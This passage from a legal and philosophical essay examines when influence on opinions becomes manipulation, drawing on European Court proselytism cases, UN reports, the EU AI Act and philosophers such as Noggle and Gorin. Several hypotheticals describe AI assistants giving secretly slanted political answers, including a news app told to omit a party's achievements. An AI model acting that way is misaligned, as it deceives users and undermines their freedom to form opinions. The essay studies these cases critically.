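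Shaheed's follow-up questions do more to separate cases. He asks whether the influencer uses the power to promote one narrative and exclude others, and whether that use is limited, transparent, consistent and easy for the recipient to change or appeal. A chatbot is rather easy to change or appeal, since the voter can ask what the opponents say and get an answer in seconds, but she will ask only if she suspects that something is missing. To apply the test of excluded narratives, someone also has to judge which ones deserve a place. An assistant that leaves out the economists who oppose the tax has excluded something relevant, while one that leaves out a rumour that the tax is a foreign plot has not.

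Some commentators distinguish manipulation from permissible influence by whether harm was intended or caused. Others treat harm as an aggravating factor. They argue that an influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making may impair her freedom of thought even if it leads to a result most people consider good. The second view is stronger if freedom of thought is an absolute right, because requiring harm would allow a health ministry to invent vaccination figures to save children's lives.

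Harm is also a poor guide for an assistant in political conversations. Whether a voter is harmed by coming to support a tax depends on whether the tax is a good idea. An assistant that used its own answer to that question to check its neutrality would already be taking a side. Harm is a less partisan idea in medicine or personal finance, but the assistant still won't see what the user does next.

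Shaheed says that his list is not exhaustive and that the weight of each factor may change from case to case. For software that filters what children see, a court might give priority to the imbalance of power. Between parents and children, where such an imbalance is normal, it might require evidence of harm. This flexibility suits a judge with months to hear evidence, but the list includes no rule for how many factors must be present or what to do when they conflict. For the secretly instructed voter guide, consent, concealment and power all point towards manipulation. If the bias comes from training and nobody knows about it, two careful people could apply the same list and disagree.

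### Missionaries before the European Court

Courts have rarely had to distinguish persuasion from improper influence. The European Court of Human Rights has done so in two cases about proselytism, the attempt to convert someone to another religion. Both arose from a 1930s Greek law that made it a crime to try to "intrude on" the beliefs of a person of another faith by means such as inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety.

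In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki at her home in Crete. He told her that he brought good news, talked about pacifism, and read to her from scripture. She said the visit lasted ten or fifteen minutes and did not influence her beliefs. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police, and a court sentenced Kokkinakis to four months in prison. An appeal court reduced this to three months and converted it into a fine. The appeal judges held against him that he had analysed the passages so skilfully that she, lacking a grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him. By that standard, an AI assistant would be guilty whenever it argued well and knew more than its user.

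In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of religion includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because without it the freedom to change one's religion would probably remain a "dead letter". The court distinguished this from improper proselytism, which it declined to define in general terms. It took its examples from a 1956 report drawn up under the World Council of Churches: offering material or social advantages to win members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. The court found that Kokkinakis's conviction breached article 9 because the Greek courts had repeated the wording of the statute without showing what he had done that was improper. Pettiti (1993), in *Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Pettiti*, went further than the majority and argued that the Greek law itself was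 contrary to article 9.

The Court returned to the law in *Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998). Three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert airmen below them in rank, as well as some civilians. One airman, Athanassios Kokkalis, testified that one officer had raised religion with him about thirty times and another about fifty. He said they were always polite but that it bothered him. Another airman, Georgios Antoniadis, felt obliged to take part because the officers were his superiors. The Court found no evidence of threats or inducements, and accepted that the officers might not have applied the pressure consciously. It still allowed Greece to punish them, reasoning that a junior in the armed forces cannot easily withdraw from a conversation that a superior has started, so an exchange of ideas that would be harmless among civilians can amount to harassment.

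By contrast, the Court found no improper pressure in the officers' approaches to Anastassia Zounara, a civilian. Her marriage was breaking down after her husband joined the Church, and she sought the officers out to understand why he had changed. Over about five months they urged her to join too, and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off contact. The Court thought her distress did not call for special protection, partly because she had managed to leave. That seems generous to the officers, since she left only after her mental health had suffered, and someone who never manages to leave can't show in the same way that they were able to resist.

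Under these judgments, improper persuasion may involve inducements, pressure on people in distress, or hierarchy. Hierarchy decided the second case because the airmen could not comfortably end the conversation. Most users of an assistant, like Mrs Zounara, can end it easily, since they can close the window. A claimant who must use a benefits office's assistant, or a pupil whose school requires one for homework, is closer to the airmen. The one-sided reply about the tax would therefore be more objectionable in the benefits office than in a general chatbot. An assistant can often tell from an operator's instructions where it is being used. It can also see an inducement, such as a discount for signing a petition, and notice distress when a user writes that her marriage is collapsing.

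Concealment is prominent in Shaheed's list but had little influence on the outcome of either case. Mrs Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let the couple in if she had known they were Jehovah's Witnesses. Kokkalis said the officers at first hid from him that they were not Orthodox. The Court did not base its conclusions on either fact.

These cases need care when applied elsewhere, because the Court was judging restrictions on the persuader, not violations of the target's inner forum. The missionaries brought the complaints, relying on their freedom to manifest their religion. That right is qualified, so the Court could weigh their conduct against the rights of others and ask whether punishing them was necessary in a democratic society. It held that Greece could punish the officers, but never that they had violated an airman's freedom of thought. A state may restrict plenty of conduct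 that no absolute right forbids. The Court came closest to addressing the inner forum in the first case, when it remarked that improper proselytism is incompatible with respect for other people's freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

*Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) still finds "guiding criteria" in the proselytism cases for the wider problem of undue influence. It adds that the line may be easier to draw separately in each context than at the level of human rights. The two Greek cases support this point, since words that were acceptable in a living room were punishable in a barracks.

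### Direct and indirect interventions

Bublitz and another legal scholar, Reinhard Merkel, begin with how an influence reaches the mind. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electrode, changes the brain without psychological processing. People perceive an indirect intervention, such as a picture or a sentence, through their senses and then process it. Bublitz and Merkel presume that influences working through conscious, uncoerced processes, including persuasion, are legitimate, though some turn out not to be. They do not extend this presumption to direct interventions on people who have not consented. Bublitz defends the distinction at more length in *Why Means Matter*, where he argues that it does not depend on treating mind and brain as separate.

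Douglas and Forsberg use an example to show why it matters how an effect is produced. A man who makes you retch by putting something in your drink has violated your bodily integrity, but he hasn't if he makes you retch by telling you a disgusting story. The effect on your body is the same, but you could have stopped listening to the story.

Every reply from a chat assistant is indirect, so each is presumed legitimate at first, including the one-sided reply about the tax. The distinction explains well why lawyers worry more about brain implants than about leaflets, but it does not help them tell an acceptable leaflet from an unacceptable one. Bublitz and Merkel do not claim that the route alone decides every case. Their examples of interference include an online store that uses subliminal images, which are also indirect because they enter through the eyes.

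A common objection is that all influences, including conversation, work on the brain. Bublitz grants this, and Focquaert and Schermer (2015) agree, quoting him in *Moral Enhancement* as saying that the first effect of talk therapy, drugs and brain stimulation is a physical process in the brain. Their exchange is about how much control people keep over a change in themselves, and Bublitz suggests that taking an active part in the change is one aspect of control. Control is a better basis for telling persuasion from interference than the route of the influence alone, but it comes in degrees. A user who argues with an assistant for an hour has more control than one who skims the first paragraph of its reply.

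Other critics doubt that the law needs a right to mental integrity. Douglas and Forsberg think that Bublitz and Merkel move too quickly from the claim that states must not invade people's minds to the claim that people have a right against it. Perhaps states should refrain simply because such invasions usually do more harm than good. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, attributes two further challenges to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel: familiar rights may already provide the needed protection, and a right to mental integrity may demand too much, because we have no general duty to leave other people's minds uninfluenced.

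In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defends a right against some actions that alter people's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the change. A pill that makes someone favour a tax, for example, works whether or not there is any good reason to favour it. The same test applies to drugs and language, so some uses of language might fail it too, such as repeating a slogan until it feels true.

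The one-sided reply would probably pass a test of mental processes. The voter reads three relevant facts and moves towards supporting the measure, as a reasonable person given only those facts would. Her reasoning is sound, but the assistant's selection of evidence is at fault, and the test won't detect that unless it is extended to cover how evidence is selected.

### A threshold for online manipulation

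Keese and Leiser, in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference* (2025), propose a test designed for the internet. Covert influence undermines mental autonomy, they argue, but it interferes with freedom of thought only when it does so in a "sufficiently global manner". To decide whether it has, they would look at these points:

1. whether the influence, or the person behind it, was hidden;
2. whether the target belonged to a vulnerable category, or the influencer had more information or power;
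3. whether the influence was aimed at a thought of a certain cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance, or at mental processes linked with core aspects of "external autonomy", which presumably means being able to act on one's own decisions;
4. how often the influence occurred and how long it lasted.

The test usefully excludes trivial influences, so a single hidden advertisement for shampoo would not violate anyone's human rights. It also suits AI assistants, since someone may talk to the same one every day for a year. The proselytism cases give some support for considering repeated contact. The Court noted that the officers had been persistent with the airmen, and that one officer had preached to a civilian family on a single occasion.

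Suppose the campaign group's voter guide gives our voter its slanted answer. The group hid its influence, it had more information than she did, and a view about taxation is serious enough. But she asked only once and read the reply in a minute, so under this test it probably does not interfere with her freedom of thought, though a year of similar replies to her political questions might.

That result reveals a weakness in the threshold. A single lie on the night before a referendum can do more damage than months of mild bias, because voters have no time to find out the truth. Like other thresholds of seriousness, this one is also applied to one person at a time, so it misses a slight slant that reaches many voters.

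The second point has a different problem. A difference in information is enough to satisfy it, and with an assistant there nearly always is one, so it excludes almost nothing. A court that relies on the alternative, a vulnerable category, may exclude too much. Yildirim-Vranckaert cites behavioural research on conspiracy theories that suggests people need no particular personality traits to be open to manipulation, and criticises laws that protect only certain groups. With enough data, a manipulator can find a weak spot in almost anybody. The third point takes its language about cogency and seriousness from the European Court, so Bublitz's complaint that the Court developed it for outward conduct applies here too.

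### Judging manipulation without proof of an effect

So far the tests leave open whether a complainant must show that the influence worked. Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, argues that this should not be required, and that courts should treat manipulation as an objective concept that does not depend on any subjective effect on the individual. Otherwise, Teo argues, the right will have little practical meaning when AI systems can individually tailor the choices they present to a great many people at once. Teo also wants states to create the conditions in which people can think freely, as well as refrain from manipulating them.

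The practical case for this is strong because nobody can observe the inner forum, and even the voter may not know whether the reply changed her mind or she was already coming to support the tax. O'Callaghan and colleagues make a related point about psychiatric treatment, where people's own reports are one way to detect a violation of their freedom of thought, but the violation may have damaged their ability to report it.

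The evidence about Nikolaos Kafkas, the third airman in the Larissis case, shows how hard it is to prove an effect. Kafkas converted, and told the Greek appeal court that the officers had put no pressure on him and that he had approached one of them himself to ask why the officer was so peaceful. His father said that the officers had exploited their rank and used special skills of persuasion. The Greek judges believed the father. The European Court of Human Rights deferred to them and concluded that Kafkas "must have felt" constrained to some extent. Five members of the European Commission of Human Rights had earlier dissented on the conviction concerning Kafkas (Schermers, Rozakis and colleagues, 1996, *Larissis and Others v. Greece*).

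Teo's approach would avoid the discomfort of judges telling a grown man that he felt pressure he denies feeling. A court would ask what the officers did, including whether they promised leave to airmen who visited their church, as the father alleged. It would not need to decide whether Kafkas's faith was really his own. The approach would also help with slants that reach many people, because a regulator could examine an assistant's replies across thousands of conversations without tracing any one user's opinion.

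But if the effect no longer matters, courts need another way to identify manipulative conduct. "Objective" describes how a court should decide, but doesn't specify what it should look for. Without a fairly specific list of techniques, judges might condemn any rhetoric they find too effective.

O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that current fears about technology and the mind may have some features of a moral panic, a reaction to a threat out of all proportion to the harm. They cite the 1950s belief that gory comic books produced juvenile delinquents. Requiring proof of an effect is one protection against bans based on similar fears. Dropping that requirement may still be right, since the law punishes attempted fraud even when the victim sees through it. But whoever then decides which techniques to forbid should have good evidence that they do what people fear, from experiments if not from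 the individual complainant. The EU takes a different approach in its statutory test for manipulative AI.

### What each test requires someone to know

The tests differ in how much an assistant could check for itself during a conversation.

| Test | What someone applying it to a conversation would need to know | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Whether the reply contains a threat or penalty | The assistant, from its own draft |
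| Direct or indirect route | Whether anything acts on the user's brain other than through the senses | Anyone: in an ordinary chat, nothing does |
| Consent | What the user asked for, and whether she was able to agree and knew enough to do so | The assistant can see the request, but often not the user's age or capacity |
| Concealment | Whether anyone intends to influence the user, and whether a reasonable user would notice | The operator and developer; the assistant can see the operator's instructions but may be unaware of bias from its training |
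| Asymmetrical power | Which relevant views the reply leaves out, and how easily the user could get them | The assistant, in part |
| Harm | What the user believes or does afterwards, and whether she is worse off | Usually nobody during the conversation |
| Inducements, distress and hierarchy | Whether the reply offers a reward, whether the user is in distress, and whether she can leave without a penalty | The assistant for rewards and for distress the user mentions; the operator for the cost of leaving |
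| Sensitivity to reasons | Whether the reply works by giving the user reasons to weigh | The assistant, roughly, from the technique; researchers, from experiments |
| "Sufficiently global" effect on autonomy | Who is behind the influence, how vulnerable the user is, how serious the subject is, and how often similar influence has occurred | The developer or operator, if the product keeps a history |
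| Objective manipulation | Which techniques the reply uses | The assistant, once someone has specified the forbidden techniques |

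## What binds AI companies

The Covenant is a treaty between states, so only a state can break it. Yong-Joo Kang could take South Korea to the UN Human Rights Committee because South Korea had joined the treaty. Our voter cannot do the same to the company behind her assistant, however slanted its answer about the tax was. Lawyers say the right lacks horizontal effect, meaning one private party cannot invoke it directly against another. A few national constitutions, including South Africa's, do bind private parties to some rights.

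When the state runs the assistant, the right applies in full. A health ministry that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for what it tells parents, whoever trained the model. The absolute right can therefore apply to a model on a government website but not to the same model in a commercial app.

International law applies to private companies indirectly. It requires states to protect people from them, and it sets standards that companies should follow voluntarily.

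### The state's duty to protect

Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires states both to respect the rights and to ensure them. To respect freedom of opinion, a government must leave people's opinions alone, and to ensure it, the government must also stop others from interfering. Kaye (2018), the UN's independent expert on freedom of opinion and expression, applied this second duty to AI in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, a report to the General Assembly. He listed legislation, conditions on the AI that public bodies buy, and industry codes among the means open to states. His successor, Khan (2021), wrote in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* that a state must make sure that others, "including businesses", do not interfere with the right.

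The European Convention works in a similar way. Its protection of freedom of expression includes the freedom to hold opinions. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that freedom of expression can require protective measures "even in the sphere of relations between individuals". It adds that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a case about generative AI.

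The right protects people less strictly against companies than against the state. A state can fully obey an absolute ban on its own interference by not interfering, but it cannot prevent all interference by others. It does not break the absolute ban on torture each time a criminal gang tortures someone, provided that it has outlawed torture and investigates. Likewise, it has probably done its duty towards our voter if it has reasonable laws against manipulation and enforces them, even if some companies still manipulate people. The UN Human Rights Committee's comment on freedom of opinion also limits the duty to rights that are "amenable to application between private persons", but does not explain how far an absolute right meets that condition.

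A legislature deciding which laws are reasonable has to weigh interests, because companies have a right to speak and users have a right to hear them. The absolute right may win such a conflict once a court has found an interference, as O'Callaghan and colleagues argue, but a legislature has to write a general rule before anyone has found one. So when the influence is private, the legislature still has to weigh interests, even though making the right absolute was supposed to rule that out.

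The duty also assumes that states are strong enough to carry it out. Khan presented her final report in June 2026 at a press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*. She argued that the power of a handful of technology companies strains a system that gives states the main responsibility for protecting rights. She pointed out that a platform with three billion monthly users has more users than any country has people. She wants governments to form coalitions and prioritize breaking up digital monopolies.

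### The Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, are addressed to companies as well as states. They are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them faces no fine under them. Kaye quotes their description of themselves as a "global standard of expected conduct for all businesses wherever they operate" and goes through what they require of a company that uses AI. For a developer whose model answers questions about ballot measures, the steps might look like this:

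1. Commit publicly to respecting users' human rights in all its AI products (principle 16).
2. Look for actual and potential harm (principles 17–19). The developer could ask the model about several hundred measures, some popular with the left and some with the right, and compare what the answers leave out.
3. Prevent or reduce the harm it finds (principles 13 and 24), for instance by retraining the model or forbidding operators to give it hidden partisan instructions.
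4. Keep checking, and consult the public (principles 20–21), since the next version of the model may lean differently.
5. Give people a way to complain and have the harm put right (principles 22, 29 and 31).

The second step suits AI assistants well, because a developer can run tests to find a slight slant that no voter could see from her own conversation. The complaints step is much weaker, because a voter who doesn't know that the answer left out the opposing economists has no reason to complain.

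Harm reduction is also hard to reconcile with an absolute right. A factory that halves its pollution has done something worthwhile and may even be within the law. But if a slanted answer violates freedom of opinion, a developer that halves the number of slanted answers still violates it daily. Nobody knows how to train a model that never slants an answer, so in practice the Guiding Principles treat slant as a risk for companies to manage.

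It is hard to tell from outside whether companies do manage it. Khan wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether the social media platforms had examined their business models at all in their human rights checks. In October 2025 she and her counterparts at three regional organisations adopted the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which urges states to make such checks compulsory at every stage of an AI system's life. It also asks companies to publish the results and let independent experts examine them. That would be an improvement, because users get little protection from a commitment that only the company can verify.

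### What international bodies have concluded about AI and opinion

A company has to know what counts as interference before it can look for it. International bodies have discussed automated influence in increasingly firm language since at least 2018, but they have hardly improved their definitions.

Kaye, writing about search engines and news feeds, noted that newspaper editors have always put some stories on the front page to influence readers, and that advertisers have always tried to create desires. But AI lets companies select material for each user on a much larger scale. A few companies also handle most searches, so users find it hard to go elsewhere and may take the ranking for an objective picture. Kaye concluded that this raised "more questions than answers", without claiming that it violated freedom of opinion. He asked companies at least to explain how they select content and to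 check their systems for political bias. His worry about false objectivity applies even more to an assistant. A search engine displays the headlines of pages the user doesn't open, while an assistant may give her a finished answer without indicating what it left out.

In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, issued a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The Committee warned that "sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion" may affect people's right to form opinions. It encouraged governments to hold public debates about where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins, and suggested that manipulation might be subliminal or exploit people's vulnerabilities and cognitive biases. Nearly seven years later, the Council of Europe warned in its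 guidance note that AI could shift opinions on a large scale through "permissible persuasion or unacceptable manipulation", but did not explain there how to tell them apart.

The note is more useful on where the influence comes from. It traces sycophancy to the stage at which developers adapt a model to users' preferences, and personalised persuasion partly to memory features they add later. A regulator can therefore ask a developer about particular design choices, even if nobody at the company wanted to change anyone's politics.

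UN bodies are firmest about children. In general comment No. 25 (2021), the Committee on the Rights of the Child called for a ban on manipulative digital practices, giving software that infers children's emotions as an example. It also said states should ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Taken literally, this would rule out an automated mathematics tutor that cheers up a discouraged pupil, so governments will have to interpret it as covering only improper influence.

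Khan came closest to proposing a test. She accepted that being open to many influences is part of our autonomy, so for her the critical issue is whether the person knows about the influence and consents to it. These criteria correspond to two of Shaheed's four factors. She concluded that platform recommendations and microtargeting that influence people without their knowledge or consent "contravene the right to freedom of opinion". By that standard, almost every personalised feed would violate an absolute right, because few users know how their news feed ranks posts. Later in the same report, Khan wrote only that collecting data on users and targeting advertisements at them "may violate" the right. The cautious version seems better because, as Kaye observed, courts have said very little about interference with opinion.

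The joint declaration of 2025 is broader still. It describes sycophancy in generative AI as deceptive, and says that AI intrudes on the absolute right to form opinions wherever it undermines "human autonomy or creativity". A writing tool that makes everyone's essays blander arguably undermines creativity, but it has little in common with what South Korea did to Kang. The same sentence also describes the right as freedom from "non-consensual interference and manipulation". This is a more sensible limit, but it again raises the question of what a user has consented to.

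Khan's final report, as summarised in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, warns that chatbots can form manipulative relationships with children. It also maintains that international human rights law has no gaps and that only political will is missing. She is right that the law already places duties on states and sets expectations for companies. But even with political will, a developer could not tell whether the one-sided reply about the tax is an interference. Alegre and Shull have the better case on that point, as they want the UN Human Rights Committee to write a new general comment.

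### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. It directly binds companies that provide AI systems and those that use them professionally, roughly the developers and operators of an assistant. The bans, set out in article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list freedom of thought among the rights the bans are meant to uphold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

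Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception. A practice is illegal under it only if it meets every one of the following conditions.

The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Users read an assistant's replies consciously, so a case about an ordinary chat would normally depend on showing purposeful manipulation or deception. A campaign group that secretly instructs its AI voter guide to favour one side acts purposefully. If the slant comes from training and nobody noticed it, the developer can argue that it wasn't purposeful, though the strength of that defence depends on whether a system without intentions can manipulate.

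The Act prohibits a technique only if its objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it did not intend the distortion. *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a commentary on the law blog Privacy World, interprets the Commission's guidelines as requiring that the provider or deployer intend to cause significant harm. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which covers effects as well as objectives, includes harm that is only likely, and states in its preamble that intent to cause harm is not necessary.

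**Distorted behaviour.** The distortion must concern what a person or group does. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention opinions or beliefs.

**Impaired decision.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. This requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the technique. The Greek courts faced a similar problem with Nikolaos Kafkas, the airman who insisted he had converted freely.

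The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm** to someone. Privacy World lists physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a deceptive technique or mention impaired decisions. For example, it might cover an assistant that recognises from a user's messages that he is deep in debt and talks him into a ruinous loan. It doesn't cover biases that nearly everyone has, such as the tendency to believe something after hearing it several times.

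The guidelines also exclude two things from both bans. The first is lawful persuasion, which Privacy World describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. An assistant that argues for the tax at the voter's request would qualify. The second is manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so the Commission accepts that an AI system can manipulate people and still be lawful under article 5.

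National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and Pingen (2025) reports that they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large developer, 7% could amount to billions of euros, so it matters exactly which practices the bans cover.

### An opinion without a decision

A hypothetical news app has an assistant that answers questions about politics. The app's owner dislikes the Harbour Party and secretly instructs the assistant to mention the party's scandals and leave out its achievements whenever a user asks about it. Everything the assistant writes is true. A retired teacher who had no strong view of the party uses the app for three months and comes to regard the party as corrupt. No election takes place in that time, and he doesn't donate money, join a rival party or sign anything, so only his opinion has changed.

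The technique condition is probably met, since the owner chose the facts in order to mislead and hid the instruction. The behaviour condition is harder to meet, because the teacher has not done anything differently. An authority could reply that the objective of changing behaviour is enough, and that the owner hoped to reduce the party's vote. The article's wording allows this reading, but a court might equally hold that someone must actually have made a different decision.

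Even if the authority wins that argument, it still has to show significant harm. Thinking badly of a political party does not injure the teacher, make him ill or cost him money. If he later votes against the party, the authority could hardly call that vote a harm without taking a position on whether the party deserved his support. The Act also recognises harm to groups, but if the authority pointed to thousands of users and a lost election, it would be arguing that the outcome of a lawful vote was itself the harm.

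The ban would probably not apply. It would be much more likely to apply if the assistant had falsely told the teacher that the Harbour Party was about to confiscate savings, and he had cashed in his pension at a large loss. He would then have made an identifiable decision with a measurable cost.

Article 19(1) of the Covenant protects the opinion itself and requires none of this. The teacher has a strong complaint under Khan's test because he neither knew of the owner's instruction nor agreed to it. The AI Act thus gives decisions enforceable protection, while declarations and voluntary company standards provide most of the protection for the opinion itself. Other EU laws may help in particular cases. Khan noted that the draft Digital Services Act, since adopted, would make very large online platforms assess risks to public debate and elections, but those assessments concern the platform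 as a whole and would not give the teacher a remedy.

### Reasons to leave part of the gap open

Legislators could close the gap by deleting the conditions about decisions and harm. Any purposefully misleading AI answer that changed someone's opinion would then be illegal. To enforce that rule, an official would have to decide which facts a fair account of the Harbour Party must include. In many countries, that official would answer to a government that the party opposes.

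Laws against "false news" are open to abuse. Khan counted at least 17 states that had passed laws on problematic pandemic information within a year. Many such laws use words like "false" or "biased" without defining them, and Singapore's includes the circular definition that "a statement is false if it is false or misleading". Egypt prosecuted journalists and human rights defenders for spreading false news after they reported on human rights there. Khan also cites a count of at least 34 journalists jailed on "fake news" charges worldwide in 2020, up from one in 2012. A law against AI answers that distort opinion would be even easier to abuse, since an official could object to the emphasis of an answer that is entirely true.

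Users would lose out even under an honest government. Article 19(2) gives them a right to seek and receive information of all kinds, and Khan stresses that this right covers ideas that shock or offend, whether or not they are true. She found that platforms facing heavy fines tend to remove too much. A developer that could be fined 7% of its turnover for a badly balanced paragraph would probably have its assistant refuse to discuss parties at all. The retired teacher would then get no help comparing manifestos, and someone who reads slowly or speaks a minority language might lose the clearest explanation available. The Council of Europe's note lists personalised information for voters as one of the real benefits of chatbots, and warns that badly designed filters can become manipulation or censorship.

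These dangers justify much of article 5's narrowness. Requiring significant harm allows some manipulation, but it also keeps regulators from policing opinions. Khan prefers rules about transparency and fair procedure to rules about content, as long as the regulator is independent of the government. A law could require operators to disclose any instruction that favours or disfavours a party. The news app's owner would have broken that law on the first day, and the authority could prove it from the instruction without asking what the teacher came to believe.

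Disclosure does not help with a slant that nobody intended. The Council of Europe's note proposes addressing such slants through national observatories, staffed by independent experts, that would test AI systems continuously and publish the results. An observatory could ask the same questions about every party and compare the answers. Its staff would still have to use judgement, because a fair assistant does not treat all parties identically. If the Harbour Party's leaders have more convictions for corruption than their rivals, an accurate answer will mention corruption more often.

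## Philosophical accounts of what makes influence manipulative

A legislator can ban a practice, such as secretly instructing a model to favour one party, without deciding what makes it manipulative. But a court that treats manipulation as an interference with thought has to decide what counts as manipulation, and the lawyers' lists of factors leave much of that decision to its judgement. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation.

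Philosophical accounts of manipulation usually begin with tactics that most people would call manipulative and look for what these have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, or sulk until she gives in. A good definition should cover most of these tactics but leave out honest argument and harmless influences, such as wearing a suit to a job interview.

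### Influence that bypasses reason

On the simplest account, an influence is manipulative if it changes what someone does without engaging her capacity to reason. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a cinema flashes a message too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience then buys cola. Such advertising almost certainly never worked that well, but if it did, few people would hesitate to call it manipulation.

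Taken literally, though, the definition excludes everything Irving does. When he exaggerates, Tonya thinks about what he has told her and draws a conclusion. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in his speeches to win over religious conservatives. The voters infer that he is like them, and his plan depends on their ability to do so.

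On a looser version, the target still reasons, but manipulation brings something non-rational into her reasoning. As the philosopher Joseph Raz puts it, manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This version covers too much. A film about texting while driving may frighten viewers without telling them anything new, and someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks listeners to imagine how another person would feel. Neither seems manipulative. One could reply that emotions can be rational, as fear of texting at the wheel surely is. But then we need a way to tell which emotional appeals are rational, and the definition was supposed to provide one.

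In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He counts an influence as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he rewords this to say that a manipulative influence does not *respect* that capacity. Both definitions fit his example of a real estate company that gets tenants to think only about the monthly price of a flat and overlook the high cost of electricity, water and repairs.

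The change of wording matters for the one-sided reply about the tax. The voter reflects on three facts and reaches a conclusion, so the reply engages her capacity for deliberation. It less clearly respects that capacity, because whoever chose the facts decided in advance what she would probably conclude.

Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, objects that people don't need to deliberate about everything. We may like a drink just because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle, and there is nothing wrong with that. Yet an advertiser can manipulate this kind of liking by giving it "bad inputs", such as a spurious association between the drink and something else people enjoy. The advertiser's fault is using those inputs, not failing to make people reflect. Sunstein could accept this, since he now offers his definition only for an important set of cases.

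Many defenders of the account say that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it. Gorin, who thinks this may be the dominant view, considers several meanings of "subvert". Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law subvert people's reasoning by making them too afraid to weigh the law properly. But some manipulators only exploit a weakness that is already there. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a scarce treatment tells her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. To include him, one could define subverting someone's reasoning as stopping it from fulfilling its function, which is to guide her towards what she has good reason to do.

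Gorin uses two cases to argue that people can manipulate others with nothing but good reasons. In the first, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She finds out from polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts them and argues for them persuasively. Suppose those policies are also the right ones. Her voters then have good reasons to support her, and they act on those reasons. She still seems to have manipulated them, because she chose her arguments only to win office and bring in climate policies that most of them oppose. In the second case, a man gives an acquaintance sound advice for two months so that she will later believe an outrageous lie, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it.

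The case of the untold lie is less convincing, since the acquaintance receives only good advice. But an operator could easily carry out the same plan with an AI assistant, by running a fair voter guide for two months and then slanting its answers in the last week. Nobody could discover the plan from the early replies, because each would be accurate and balanced.

More recent accounts drop the idea that manipulators disable reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Gorin's 2018 suggestion that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's rationality remains intact. Green fits this description because she would have argued for the opposite policies if the polls had been different. Massimo Renzo proposes that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Neither proposal settles whether the relevant reasons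 are those a person accepts, those that serve her interests, or those that are actually good.

### Influence as trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend only to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator himself considers its ideal setting.

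Shakespeare's Iago is the clearest example of manipulation. He knows that Desdemona is faithful, but he convinces Othello that she is unfaithful by making insinuations and drawing his attention to a misplaced handkerchief. He also stokes a jealousy he knows is groundless. A single definition covers the false belief, the irrelevant evidence and the misplaced emotion.

It also separates honest emotional appeals from dishonest ones. A speaker who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give the children's suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves is not manipulating anyone. Jack manipulates his partner Jill when he reminds her that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family they visit for the holidays. Because the same technique can be honest in one case and dishonest in another, Noggle rejects lists of inherently manipulative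 techniques. This counts against Teo's proposal that courts treat manipulation as objective, since judges would probably need such a list.

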